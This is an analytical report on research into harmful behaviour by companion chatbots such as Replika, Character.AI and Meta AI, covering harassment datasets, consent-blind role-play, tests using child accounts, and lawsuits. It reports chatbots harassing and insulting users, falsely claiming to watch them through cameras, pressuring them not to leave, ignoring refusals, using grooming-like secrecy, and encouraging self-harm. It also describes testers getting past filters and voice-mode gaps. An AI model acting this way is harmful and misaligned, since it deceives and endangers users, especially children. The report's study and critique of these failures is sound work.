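Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit screenshots, which show a chatbot's actual words rather than a reviewer's description of what it did. The collection runs from March 2017 to March 2023 and contains 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users. The researchers found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 10,371 excerpts (29.3%), and their breakdown by category covers 10,314 instances.

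| Category | Instances | Share of harmful instances | Share of all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34% | 10.0% |
| Breaches of relationship norms, such as disregard, control or infidelity | 2,676 | 26% | 7.6% |
| False or misleading information | 1,931 | 19% | 5.5% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9% | 2.7% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7% | 2.2% |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4% | 1.2% |

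Harassment and violence accounted for 34% of the harmful instances and 10% of all excerpts. *AI companions pose risks to humans with over a dozen harmful behaviours*, a Euronews article (Desmarais, 2025), wrongly reported the 34% as a share of all the human–AI interactions.

Even the 10% covers much more than harassment of users. Sexual misconduct accounts for 1,678 instances, or 4.7% of all excerpts. The rest is physical aggression and antisocial behaviour, such as a scene where Replika proposes robbing a bank. Some users also tried to provoke the chatbot. In one popular challenge on the forum, they handed it an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do.

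Verbal abuse accounts for 658 instances, including insults to the user and to other people. Replika told people that they were worthless, that they were failures or that they couldn't even get a girlfriend. One user voted down a reply during role-play and got a stream of profanity. Such insults may arise in much the same way as unwanted advances, because a model trained on hostile text will sometimes reply with hostility. Some users on the forum suspected that "toxic users" had trained everybody else's chatbots. That is possible with a shared model, but the excerpts don't show whether it happened.

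The 29.3% figure is probably too high. Two researchers coded a random sample of 2,000 excerpts by hand and found harm in 454, or 22.7%. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, coded the other 33,390. The margin of error for a sample of 2,000 is only about two percentage points either way, so the model evidently labelled excerpts as harmful more often than the researchers would have. At the researchers' rate, the full collection would contain about 8,000 harmful excerpts instead of 10,371.

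### Why none of these figures is a rate of harm

The 800 complaints are 0.5% of all the reviews and 2.3% of the negative ones. These are shares of reviews, not users, and reviewers select themselves, so neither percentage gives the chance that Replika would harass a user. Dividing 800 by the more than 10 million users Replika had registered by October 2024 gives 0.008%, but that doesn't give the chance either, because even users who deleted the app over harassment may not have written a review. The true rate could be well above or below all three figures.

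Drexel University makes a related mistake in its announcement of the study, which says that 22% of users experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries. The 22% is a share of the 800 reviews that the researchers selected for their complaints of harassment. Those 177 complaints are about 0.1% of all the reviews.

Zhang's 29.3% has the opposite problem. Harmful replies are likely to be much more common in the collection than in ordinary use, because people post screenshots of funny, touching or shocking conversations and rarely post dull ones. Each excerpt is also only a few turns long, and one user could contribute many of them.

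Self-selected accounts still establish that the behaviour occurred. When many strangers separately describe a blurred photograph followed by a subscription offer, the product is a much more likely cause than a shared misunderstanding. The accounts can also show change over time, as long as people's reasons for writing them stay roughly the same.

### How users reacted

Reviewers most often expressed discomfort, disgust, anger or disappointment. Some had used Replika for years as a sort of listener and were sad to see it change. Others had come for help with a problem and gave up when the conversation turned sexual. A few described worse effects, including one who said the chatbot's threats to chase them had caused panic attacks and sleepless nights. Another, who had installed the app because of anxiety, called the experience traumatising and was crying while writing the review.

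Namvarpour and colleagues argue that these reactions mirror those of people harassed online by other humans, and that harassment does no less harm when it comes from a chatbot. The comparison is fair for the kinds of emotion involved, since research on online harassment also reports anger, disgust and fear. It is also consistent with the experiments on social exclusion.

The second half goes beyond the data. The study has no comparison group of people harassed by humans, and a review of at most 68 tokens can't show how bad someone felt or for how long. None of the 13 themes counts fear, panic or trauma, so it is unknown how many reviewers felt any of them. Most of the reviews quoted describe passing distress. The reports of panic and lost sleep suggest impaired daily life in a few people, but nobody followed up with them.

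Unlike a human harasser, a chatbot can't turn up at a user's workplace or send her photographs to her family, and she can delete it. These differences should matter, but some reviewers did not believe they existed. Replika told several people that it was watching them through their cameras, which was most likely made up, and some concluded that a human employee was typing the replies. They had much the same reason to be afraid as someone with a human stalker. Deleting the app is also harder for a person who relies on it for comfort. The paper compares this person to an employee who puts up with harassment to keep a job. The comparison seems too strong for most users but may not be for the loneliest.

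### Why researchers call it gendered

Most sexual harassment between people is by men against women. McGlynn and colleagues point out that with companion chatbots, a female character often harasses a male user, because most users of these apps are men. They still call the behaviour gendered, less because of who receives the advances than because the chatbot plays a stereotype of a woman, a sexual object who is always sexually available and constantly attentive to the user's feelings.

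This argument is persuasive for Replika's advertising, which sold that sort of companion, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot in "brother" mode that propositions a woman. Nobody has counted how many of the targets in the largest dataset were men, because Google Play reviews don't record the writer's gender. The claim that most were men is an inference from who uses the apps, and women report harassment too. McGlynn and colleagues cite work by Shuyi Pan and Yi Mou on women whose male Replika companions harassed them.

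### Newer apps and models

All of this evidence describes Replika as it was in 2023 or earlier, and companies have replaced their models several times since. McGlynn and colleagues found that every Replika study in their review used data from that period. More recent research covers more apps, but most of it studies small or self-selected groups.

In the most detailed study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Companions on various platforms had started unwanted sexual interactions, made aggressive or coercive statements and baited users into arguments. Some also pressured users not to leave. Because the researchers saw the chatbots' own words, the study is good evidence that the behaviour continued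 after the 2023 version of Replika. It can't show how common the behaviour is, especially because the team recruited on forums and approached people who had already written publicly about their experiences.

Larger studies of online posts find the same complaint. *Technically Love* (2026) analyses Reddit posts about romance with AI, of which 665 (20.2%) concerned risky or undesired behaviour by the chatbot. Many of these described unsolicited or exaggerated sexual advances, but the figure covers more than harassment, as it also includes posts about chatbots that acted depressed or tried to shame the user. Other users complained that their companion had lost interest in sex. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' posts, describes chatbots that carried on after an explicit refusal, so that users had to edit the replies themselves.

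*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found only a small community on Reddit that objected to how readily Character.AI's characters turned a conversation sexual, while complaints about the platform's filter on sexual content were much more common. The company had tightened the filter over several years, which may have reduced unwanted advances as well as wanted ones. Yet Meetali Jain of the Tech Law Justice Project told McGlynn and colleagues that conversations with a particular character could become sexual within seconds, and that the chatbot returned to the subject when users tried to change it. Both accounts can be true, since users write the personas and may make a character seductive. Someone who picks a character by its name and picture might then get an advance that she did nothing to prompt.

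*No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) reports on a test of Muse, an AI agent from Meta, which sexted while playing real people. The tester began a fan scenario that pushed boundaries to see whether Muse would stop it, but Muse encouraged her. Because she had begun the scenario herself, this was a failure to refuse rather than an unprompted advance.

The newest evidence on verbal abuse comes from a lawsuit in which Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI's chatbots sometimes urged users to harm themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The conversations in the filing date from 2025, and in one of them a chatbot allegedly called a user a "whale" (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi tried to get the app to behave this way in October 2026 and couldn't. His test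 is weak evidence about the app's behaviour in 2025, because the company had added safety measures in the meantime and a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next. There may be few further chances to test the app, because Character.AI is now bankrupt, according to Harrison Dupré (2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

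## Sexual and abusive role-play that the user takes part in

Many adults seek out the kind of behaviour that Replika's reviewers complained about. They pick a character because he is cruel or she is submissive, and act out scenes that would be abuse between real people. They know the scenes are fiction and can close the app. But some are still hurt, and critics fear that others are practising abuse they will later commit in real life.

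*Caught in a Mafia Romance* gives the best evidence of what people choose. It classified the written descriptions of 2,468 Character.AI personas and compared the most popular ones with a random sample.

| What the persona sets up | Most popular (1,468) | Random sample (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
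| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |

Violent personas are nearly twice as common among popular personas, so users seem to seek the theme out. The violence is more often directed at the user than at the character, and 87% of the popular personas with a stated gender include a man. A typical dark scene therefore has a dangerous man with power over the user's character, much as in a dark romance novel. One popular persona, a partner who hits the user's character when he loses his temper, had drawn more than 23 million messages. Critics worry more about male users mistreating compliant female characters.

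These figures describe personas, and the chats may have gone differently. The violent category also includes characters who merely have a violent job, such as mafia boss.

Sexual role-play happens on general-purpose assistants too. McGlynn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT conversations in which sexual role-play was the second most common use, at over 12%. Those conversations came from volunteers who got free access in return for sharing their chats, so the proportion among ordinary ChatGPT users could be very different.

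### Who abuses whom

When the chatbot's character abuses the user's character, the user is the person most likely to be harmed. The chatbot addresses its threats and insults to "you", and the user's character may closely resemble her. She may relive something that happened to her, or feel degraded after the scene ends.

A user who abuses the chatbot's character may feel ashamed, come to expect the same compliance from real partners, or get used to hurting people. Scenes about control are not always sexual. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) describes one in which the user plays an authority figure and the chatbot's character defies him.

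The user and the chatbot can also narrate a story about other characters, which is close to writing a novel together. The user is probably less likely to feel humiliated this way, but it doesn't protect real people outside the conversation who appear in the story. McGlynn and colleagues mention reports that several people harassing an American politician used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce violent sexual fantasies.

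A user can move between these arrangements within a single scene. Someone who starts by narrating a heroine in the third person may have switched to "I" twenty messages later.

### How a scene unfolds

In a hypothetical case, an adult woman picks a persona named Viktor, a gang leader whose author describes him as cruel and possessive and says he never breaks character. The author also wrote the greeting, which opens with the user's character waking up in a locked room. The user has read the description and wants a frightening romance.

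She talks back, and Viktor threatens her. She types that her character is trembling, which makes another threat the natural next line. The scene gets harsher without anyone deciding it should. After forty messages, Viktor uses a phrase her former partner used to say. The phrase isn't in the persona, but it is a likely line for such a man. She is no longer enjoying herself, and types "Stop. Please stop."

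The model processes the user's plea to stop as the latest line in a story about a captive. Captives in fiction often plead, and their captors rarely release them mid-story, so the most likely continuation is that Viktor refuses. A filter for explicit wording will let his reply through if it contains none. The user has now begged a man to stop and watched him carry on, which may well be worse for her than the line that upset her.

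McGlynn and colleagues call this consent-blind role-play, because the system treats refusal or distress as part of the story. A hypothetical example shows why the problem is hard to avoid. Suppose users in scenes like this one type "stop" 300 times in character and 20 times as themselves. A system that always chooses the likelier reading will treat every "stop" as part of the story, so it will be right about 94% of the time but miss all 20 real requests.

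The chatbot could pause and ask whether the plea is real, but that would interrupt 300 people to reach 20. The pause is worth it if ignoring a real plea is more than 15 times as bad as a needless interruption. That seems easy to accept when the alternative is a panic attack. But a company that trains its model on user ratings may conclude that the pause isn't worth it, because the 300 can rate the interruption poorly and the 20 may leave without rating anything.

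People who practise BDSM have long used safewords. Partners agree beforehand on a word that has no place in the scene, such as "pineapple", so that "stop" can be part of the script without anyone having to guess whether it is meant. A safeword typed to a language model is only more text unless the software acts on it from outside the story. A plain statement such as "this really happened to me and I'm upset" should work better than "stop", because Viktor's captive would be unlikely to say it. But the instruction never to break character makes the model more likely to continue the role-play anyway.

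The user can always close the app, a protection that someone trapped in a room with an abuser doesn't have. But when they reopen it, the scene will usually be where they left it.

### Tests of refusal and the rules behind them

The journalist and campaigner Laura Bates tried abusive scenes on several companion apps. In the test that McGlynn and colleagues cite, she introduced a rape scenario on an app called EVA AI. The character said no and described shuddering, but the conversation went on. *How A Week Spent Making Friends With AI Bots Was Scarier* (Bates, 2025) reports that another character eagerly agreed to such a scenario. When Bates tried to start a violent scene with her Replika companion, it told her to slow down and threatened to end the chat, but it was friendly again moments later when she asked about something else.

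In *Misogyny in the metaverse*, a review of Bates's book *The New Age of Sexism*, Bailey (2025) reports that when Replika refused again, Bates's male alter ego threatened to delete the app, and the chatbot agreed to reconsider. Only one person ran these tests.

Bates complains that the virtual women cannot say no. The EVA AI character did say no, but it made no difference because the refusal was only a line in the scene. The consent at issue here is the character's, whereas with Viktor's captive it was the user's, and a user whose "stop" is ignored is trapped in something she no longer wants. Nobody is trapped when a character's "no" is ignored, and an adult with a fantasy about overcoming resistance has got what he asked for. The objection to the EVA AI scene therefore has to rest on what it may teach the user.

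McGlynn and colleagues also read Character.AI's public policies to see what should happen in an abusive scene. The rules prohibit pornography, nudity, grooming and graphic violence, while encouraging "bold storytelling". They do not mention rape or incest as role-play themes, and none of the public documents explains whether the model should refuse, interrupt or leave an abusive scene. The terms make users solely responsible for the content they submit, even though the model writes about half of every conversation.

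The study relied on public documents, so the company may have had safeguards it didn't describe. McGlynn and colleagues go too far when they write that abusive scenarios "are not prohibited in practice". Users quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* complained that the filter blocked even cuddling and kissing, and sometimes cut replies off midway. They also noticed that characters could still write degrading things. A filter aimed at sexual wording can block a consensual kiss but miss a threat to a pleading character.

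The study's executive summary mistakenly attributes a menu of abusive categories, including rape and incest, to Character.AI. The chapter on role-play and its screenshot show the menu on Chub AI, a much less restricted site where people share character cards.

### How little research there is

McGlynn and colleagues searched seven academic databases and general search engines for work on chatbots and violence against women and girls, finishing in January 2026. Of the 2,345 potentially relevant studies they found, only 12 academic ones addressed the subject. Five of the 12 were peer-reviewed, and one explicitly described its subject as violence against women. The team also included four reports from organisations such as UNESCO.

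Twelve in 2,345 is about half a percent, but that figure exaggerates the neglect. The search paired words such as "ChatGPT" with words such as "harm", so it was bound to return many papers on other subjects, such as biased training data. Twelve is still very few for products with millions of users. The review also excluded studies of men abusing chatbots as related but outside its subject. Those studies are the closest to role-play in which the user abuses the character, so the review can't show how much is known about that kind of role-play.

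With so little direct evidence, the case that role-play harms people depends heavily on comparisons with virtual reality, live role-play and pornography.

### Harm to the person in the scene

A scene could bring back the trauma of a past assault. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* reports that one Reddit user posted a screenshot of a chatbot describing coercive sexual behaviour and warned anyone else triggered by descriptions of sexual assault. This is good evidence that a chatbot's text can set off such a reaction. But the paper presents the case as an unexpected escalation, so it is only weak evidence of how people react to a coercive scene they chose.

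Accounts of distress also come from virtual reality. Bailey mentions a tester who reported being groped in Horizon Worlds, Meta's virtual world, in 2021. Bates saw a sexual assault there within two hours of entering, and argues that such assaults are traumatising. Like the LambdaMOO case, these accounts suggest that a simulated assault can hurt someone without physical contact. They are otherwise a poor comparison for chatbot role-play, because a real person attacked those users, who had not consented. A woman who chose Viktor is in a similar position only once the role-play continues despite her refusal.

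Humiliation might also continue after the role-play ends. Live role-players, who act out characters in person, call the carry-over of feelings between character and player "bleed". Markus Montola studied it in *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing* (2010) by interviewing 15 people who had played two deliberately harrowing games, one about a gang rape. Some had cried or shown physical signs of stress, yet almost all valued the experience.

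So feeling terrible during a scene isn't proof of harm, and may even be the point of the scene. But Montola's players were experienced, had chosen these games, and played with people who could see how they were doing and talk about it afterwards. A chatbot user has no such people with her in the scene. Her app may also prolong the scene if it saves a note of it and the character brings it up the next day. The nearest direct evidence is in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, which found that teenagers didn't always clearly separate memories of chatbot conversations from memories of offline events. The paper concerns companionship in general and doesn't show that adults stay humiliated after a scene.

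Shame is harder to trace to the role-play itself. One user in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* was very embarrassed about spending nearly the whole day on Character.AI, rather than about the role-play. The researchers suggest that people with stigmatised sexual interests may turn to chatbots for privacy, in which case they were secretive before the role-play began. Pornography use is also mostly solitary and private, and *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence* (Grubbs et al., 2019) found that people who morally disapprove of their own use are more likely to see it as a problem. If the same holds for chatbots, some of the shame comes from the user's own values, and public condemnation of dark role-play could add to it.

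### More use, harsher scenes and higher expectations

Some people use chatbots for sex compulsively. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) identified 23 posts describing such use. It suggests that chatbots reinforce the habit because they are always accessible and can produce exactly the scene a user wants. It doesn't class compulsive sexual use as a separate type of addiction, since sexual use can occur with any of the three types it describes.

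Escalation can also mean that the scenes become more extreme, but the evidence for this is much weaker. One user in the same study got frustrated with Character.AI's filter and looked for chatbots without one. He may have wanted harsher material, or just a scene that didn't stop at a kiss. Bailey argues that men could tire of an unresponsive sex doll and seek out a real woman, just as pornography viewers become desensitised and look for more extreme material, but offers no data for either claim.

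Because each chatbot reply builds on the last, a scene can get darker while the user's taste stays the same. A month of increasingly violent transcripts would therefore not prove that the user had come to need more violence. To test for that, researchers would have to look at what the user asked for at the start of each new scene.

Role-play may also change what people expect from partners, and not always for the worse. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions, apparently the same interviews used in Chen and Hiniker's paper on break-ups. Some became more confident about waiting for a partner who would treat them well. Others developed unrealistic expectations or lost interest in relationships with people. A user in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* was sure they would never find a partner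 as perfect as the chatbot.

Both studies are about romance in general, and neither shows whether users come to expect that a partner's refusal can be overcome, which would be more worrying. Pornography offers a partial comparison, since critics such as Bailey argue that it has led young men to expect practices such as choking. But unlike a film, which is the same for every viewer, a chatbot follows the user's lead, so it might do more to reinforce expectations he already has than to teach him new ones.

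### Rehearsal of abuse

McGlynn and colleagues' most serious charge is that simulated abuse can desensitise users and let them rehearse violence against women. They argue this from how immersive and personalised role-play is, and don't measure it. Bates found long online discussions in which men competed to post screenshots of how badly they had treated their AI companions. One man described insulting and hitting his companion, then begging her to forgive him, a sequence familiar from domestic violence. Bates also worries about what a potentially abusive man learns when the chatbot is cheerful again moments after he has been violent.

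These posts show that some men enjoy mistreating chatbots and want an audience for it, but not what the men do offline. Some may have been violent before they installed the app, and others may never hurt anyone.

Researchers have studied the equivalent question about pornography for decades and still disagree. In *A Meta-Analysis of Pornography Consumption and Actual Acts of Sexual Aggression in General Population Studies* (2016), Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus combined 22 studies from seven countries and found that people who used more pornography were more likely to be sexually aggressive. Violent content may have strengthened the link. In *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2022), Ferguson and Hartley found no convincing link for non-violent pornography and only a weak correlation for the violent kind. They concluded that the data couldn't show whether pornography makes men aggressive or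 aggressive men choose violent pornography.

The same ambiguity would affect any survey of chatbot users. Role-play might have a stronger effect than pornography because the user acts out the abuse himself and the character responds to him, or a weaker one because most of it is text about fictional people, while pornography shows real bodies. It could plausibly serve as rehearsal for a small number of men who are already inclined to violence. For the average user, the pornography research gives little reason to expect a large effect.

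A better study would measure people's attitudes and behaviour before they start using these apps, follow them for a year or more, and compare those who act out abuse with those who use the same apps for ordinary romance.

### The case for dark role-play

Fantasies about force are common, including among women. *Women's Erotic Rape Fantasies* (2008), a research review by Critelli and Bivona, reported that between 31% and 57% of women have had fantasies of being forced into sex. Such a fantasy is not a wish to be assaulted, because the woman imagining it has control that a victim lacks over who is there, what happens and when it ends. Readers have long bought romance novels about dangerous men, so the popularity of mafia bosses on Character.AI is little evidence of a problem.

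Role-play with a chatbot is more surprising than a private fantasy, and users enjoy the surprise. It is also safer in some ways than acting out the scene with a partner, because nobody can be physically injured and no partner has to play a part they dislike. On many apps, users can delete a reply they dislike, rewrite it or ask for another, then continue the scene. This gives them more control than they have with a novel or a human partner, as long as they are calm enough to use it.

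Users describe benefits. One person quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* replays situations that had set off mental health episodes, because in a chat they can't get hurt or hurt anyone else. They call this an important part of their recovery. Another likes to show the chatbots how to do BDSM in a healthy way. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a teenager says fiction gives them enough distance from painful experiences to process them more easily.

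The evidence on survivors of abuse comes mostly from play between people. *Curative Kink* (Cascalheira et al., 2021) reports interviews with survivors of early abuse who practised BDSM, some of whom described it as a way of reclaiming power. Our Wave's *Intentional By Design* cites a survey of 645 people, 259 of them survivors of sexual assault, in which at least one in four were using AI chatbots. They used them for support rather than role-play, so the survey doesn't show whether acting out a scene with a chatbot helps.

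Abusive role-play could plausibly help a survivor for the same reason that BDSM does, because she decides how the scene goes this time. But it can only help in this way if her refusal has an effect. If she says no and the chatbot's character carries on, she has rehearsed the original experience instead of a better ending. Role-play that ignores refusal is therefore a problem for defenders of dark role-play as well as its critics. According to The Daily Perspective's *The Chatbot Dom* (2026), which summarises reporting by Wired, a growing number of adults use companion apps to explore BDSM, while some people in established BDSM communities object on grounds of consent.

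The accounts of benefit have the same weakness as the accounts of harm, since people choose whether to post them. Pang and colleagues interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI and concluded that the chatbot amplifies whatever emotional state the user is already in. If so, the same scene could reassure one person and upset another, which may explain why the accounts differ so much. But everyone they interviewed was still in such a relationship, so the study missed people who had left because it hurt them.

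Heavy restriction also has drawbacks. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* warns that it may drive people to less regulated sites, as happened with the user who went looking for a chatbot without a filter. For role-play between adults and invented characters, the evidence for making sure the chatbot stops when the user says "stop" is much stronger than the evidence for banning the scenes.

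## Sexualised and abusive conversations with minors

Sexual conversations with an adult chatbot character can harm a child even if the child enjoys them and goes back to them every evening. A chatbot that stopped when the user said "stop" would therefore do little for a 13-year-old who doesn't want to stop, although it would solve much of the problem for adults.

### Why age changes the analysis

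The case for dark role-play rests on consent, because an adult knows roughly what she is choosing and can leave. A child can want something without being able to judge what it will do to them, which is why the law doesn't treat a child's agreement to sex with an adult as consent. A chatbot isn't an adult, and teenagers have long read explicit novels and written sexual fan fiction. These facts weaken the case against sexual role-play somewhat for a 17-year-old, or for a flirtation between two teenage characters, but very little for a 12-year-old whose chatbot plays a grown man and answers her personally.

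The risks also change as children grow up. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, written with guidance from a mental health lab at Stanford, suggests that younger children may confuse fantasy with reality, while preteens may get attached to a character as if it were a friend. Teenagers may use a companion to avoid the difficulties of real relationships.

Adolescents may also trust a friendly chatbot more readily than adults do. Robbie Torney told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Common Sense Media that constant affirmation works especially well on teenagers because they are highly attuned to their peers' approval (*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025). He added that the brain keeps maturing until the mid-twenties. That may be true, but it would justify protecting many adults too and doesn't explain why the limit should be 18.

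Finally, a child has little experience to compare the chatbot's behaviour with. An adult who reads that lovers always keep secrets can remember relationships in which they didn't, but a 12-year-old may be learning for the first time what a relationship is. The paediatrician Jenny Radesky, whose comments appear in ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, considers teenagers' curiosity about sex natural, but worries that romances with powerful adult characters could give children a distorted idea of intimacy and boundaries.

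All of this is reasoning from what researchers know about child development. Nobody has compared how the same sexual conversation affects children and adults.

### Grooming without a groomer

Grooming is the process by which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. A chatbot can reproduce the main features of grooming through the ordinary workings of a language model, without any intent to abuse.

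| Feature | Why a human groomer does it | How a chatbot can come to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | To make the child feel chosen | Training on human approval favours praise |
| Secrecy | To avoid discovery | Stories of forbidden love are full of secrets, so a model continuing one is likely to add some |
| Isolation | To remove people who might step in | A sycophantic model agrees when a child complains about parents or friends |
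| Gradual sexualisation | To make each step seem small | Each reply builds on the last, and romantic scenes tend to become more intimate |

Researchers from ParentsTogether Action, an American advocacy group, posed as children on Character.AI. Characters called the relationship special, told the child to hide it from their parents and proposed being alone together. One asked a tester to move to a "private chat" after the platform's filter had blocked a message, although the chat was already private.

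ParentsTogether Action compares that request to the way sexual predators meet a child on a public site and then move the conversation somewhere unmonitored. The group asks whether Character.AI trained its model on predatory conversations. That is possible, but people also propose private chats online for innocent reasons. The request looks more like imitation than a plan, since there was nowhere more private to go.

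The comparison with grooming also fails in other ways. A human groomer picks a child, conceals his purpose and often wants to meet the child or obtain photographs to use for blackmail. A chatbot has no sexual interest in anyone. Much of the danger of grooming lies in the abuse that follows it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot usually leads to no further abuse.

A girl may learn from a chatbot that affection from adults has to stay secret, even if nobody meant to teach her that. This could make her easier for a human abuser to groom, although nobody has tested whether it does.

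Chatbots can also fail children who are already dealing with a human groomer. A ParentsTogether Action tester posing as a 13-year-old described lying to her parents so that she could visit an adult she had met online, and a "therapist" character praised the plan. Torney describes a similar failure by Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and WhatsApp. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old described sexual attention from a teacher, the assistant asked follow-up questions but never suggested telling a trusted adult.

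These failures matter because children take such problems to chatbots. Thorn's *As AI Becomes Part of Kids’ Response to Online Harm* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17, of whom 27% had experienced a sexual interaction online. These children were twice as likely to ask a chatbot for help as children who had been bullied online. A bad answer could leave a child in contact with an abuser even if the chatbot wrote nothing sexual.

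### Tests with child accounts

In September 2025, the child-safety groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative published the largest set of tests. Adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action opened Character.AI accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. For each child, they chose ten characters that might appeal to that child, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five. They then dropped the characters that gave dull or repetitive answers and had longer conversations with the remaining 26.

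In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, or one every 4.5 minutes (the group rounds this to five).

| Category | Harmful replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | 44% |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | 26% |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 | 15% |
| Mental health risks | 58 | 9% |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | 7% |

The largest category, with 296 replies, includes simulated sexual acts, but also flirting, excessive praise and non-sexual touching such as stroking the child's face. Flirting by an adult character with a 12-year-old is a failure in itself, but the group doesn't say how many replies belong to each type, so the total doesn't show how often the conversations became explicitly sexual.

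The rate also comes largely from a selected group of characters. The first round took 12.5 hours, and the rest of the time, about three-quarters of the total, went to the 26 characters that had taken up a user's ideas and added their own. A child who chose characters at random would probably have received fewer harmful replies per hour.

The testers raised sensitive subjects in some chats and the characters did so in others, but the count doesn't separate the two. In some of the published examples, the tester posing as a child declared love or proposed going further. In another, a teacher character asked for secrecy before the tester had shown any romantic interest. ParentsTogether Action has published the full transcripts, so someone could still count the two kinds of chat separately.

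In Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators*, Torney says his team found it "all too easy" to get around the safeguards, though companies often object that testers have to work hard to find weaknesses. Teenagers also steer chatbots out of curiosity, and the safeguards in a product for teenagers have to work when they do. Because the testers steered the conversations, the tests are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary child meets this behaviour, but they are still good evidence that the safeguards failed.

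Character.AI had announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024. In three of the published conversations, a filter stopped a sexual message, but each time the character continued the romance afterwards. In another chat, the platform blocked a tester from typing that she was 13, even though the character had just asked her age. A rule against giving out personal details might explain the block, but it hid her age, which should have ended the conversation.

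Common Sense Media had already tested the platform in spring 2025, using harm categories that closely follow those of Zhang and colleagues. Character.AI was the only companion platform in its tests that officially admitted teenagers. In text, the chatbots refused many, but not all, sexual prompts from teenage accounts. When testers switched to voice, some had conversations that seemed to have no safeguards for teenagers. In one, a character engaged in sexual role-play with an account modelled on a 14-year-old who had stated their age.

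Common Sense Media doesn't explain the gap between text and voice. The platform saved a transcript of each spoken exchange in the chat window, so a text filter could in principle have checked it. But the problem affected only some testers, and the assessment gives examples rather than counts, so it can't show how often either mode failed.

Other products have similar problems. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* also covers Nomi and Replika, and reports that these systems readily produced sexual misconduct and dangerous advice. Common Sense Media later tested xAI's Grok with teenage accounts and judged every mode it tried, including Kids Mode, an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

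Some chatbots play characters who are children. *Character Flaws*, a report for the research company Graphika (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), counted more than 10,000 chatbots labelled as sexualised minors. This count does not show how many users talked to them or how old those users were.

### Meta's rules for chats with children

Character.AI's failures could have been accidents. Meta had approved some of the same behaviour in writing.

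In April 2025, tests by the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would hold sexual conversations with minors, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025). That August, Horwitz reported for Reuters that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

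eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* describes the document as a 200-page set of standards for people building and training Meta's AI products. One section covered users who describe themselves as children. The document cautioned that an acceptable reply wasn't necessarily an ideal one.

Such a standard can affect a model even if nobody wants it to flirt with children. If the people who rate replies follow the document and mark a romantic answer to a 13-year-old as acceptable, training does little to discourage that answer. If the rest of the training favours warmth, the model may well produce more answers like it. We can't tell from the document how often this happened or how children responded.

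Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Republican senator Hawley (2025) complained in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that the company had retracted the rules only once they came to light, and told Meta to preserve its records for a congressional investigation. A group of state attorneys general also wrote to Meta and other AI companies to demand safeguards against the sexualisation of children, according to the Louisiana Attorney General's office.

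At the end of August, Meta changed how its chatbots respond to teenagers. Torney told the senators that the company had repeatedly claimed to have fixed the problems his organisation found, but that his team was still getting harmful replies on 12 September. The dated example in his testimony concerns disordered eating, so it is weak evidence about romantic conversations. He also presented the exchange about the teacher as proof that Meta hadn't solved its problems with sexual content. Removing a rule from written guidelines does not retrain a model already trained under it.

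### What the lawsuits allege

The gravest accounts of harm to real children come from lawsuits against Character.AI. No court has decided whether the accounts that follow are true.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide. His mother's lawsuit, filed in October 2024, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot based on a "Game of Thrones" character had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and encouraged him to take his own life. Character.AI then introduced a pop-up directing users to a suicide prevention line when self-harm came up, and said it had done more to keep suggestive content away from teenagers. The company and Google, its co-defendant, settled the case in January 2026, Horwitz reports.

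Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, a report by NPR, describes a suit that the parents of two children in Texas filed in December 2024. One child was nine when she first used the app, which allegedly exposed her to "hypersexualized" content and led her to develop sexualised behaviour too early. The other was 17 by the time of the lawsuit. A chatbot allegedly encouraged him to harm himself and convinced him that his family didn't love him. When he complained about limits on his screen time, it allegedly expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

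Character.AI lets users edit a chatbot's replies, so a transcript might not show what the chatbot originally wrote. The parents' lawyers said that the replies in the logs they cited hadn't been edited, and it should be possible to check this because the platform labels edited replies. Character.AI wouldn't discuss the lawsuit but told NPR that its separate model for teenagers made suggestive content less likely. Google stressed that Character.AI was a separate company.

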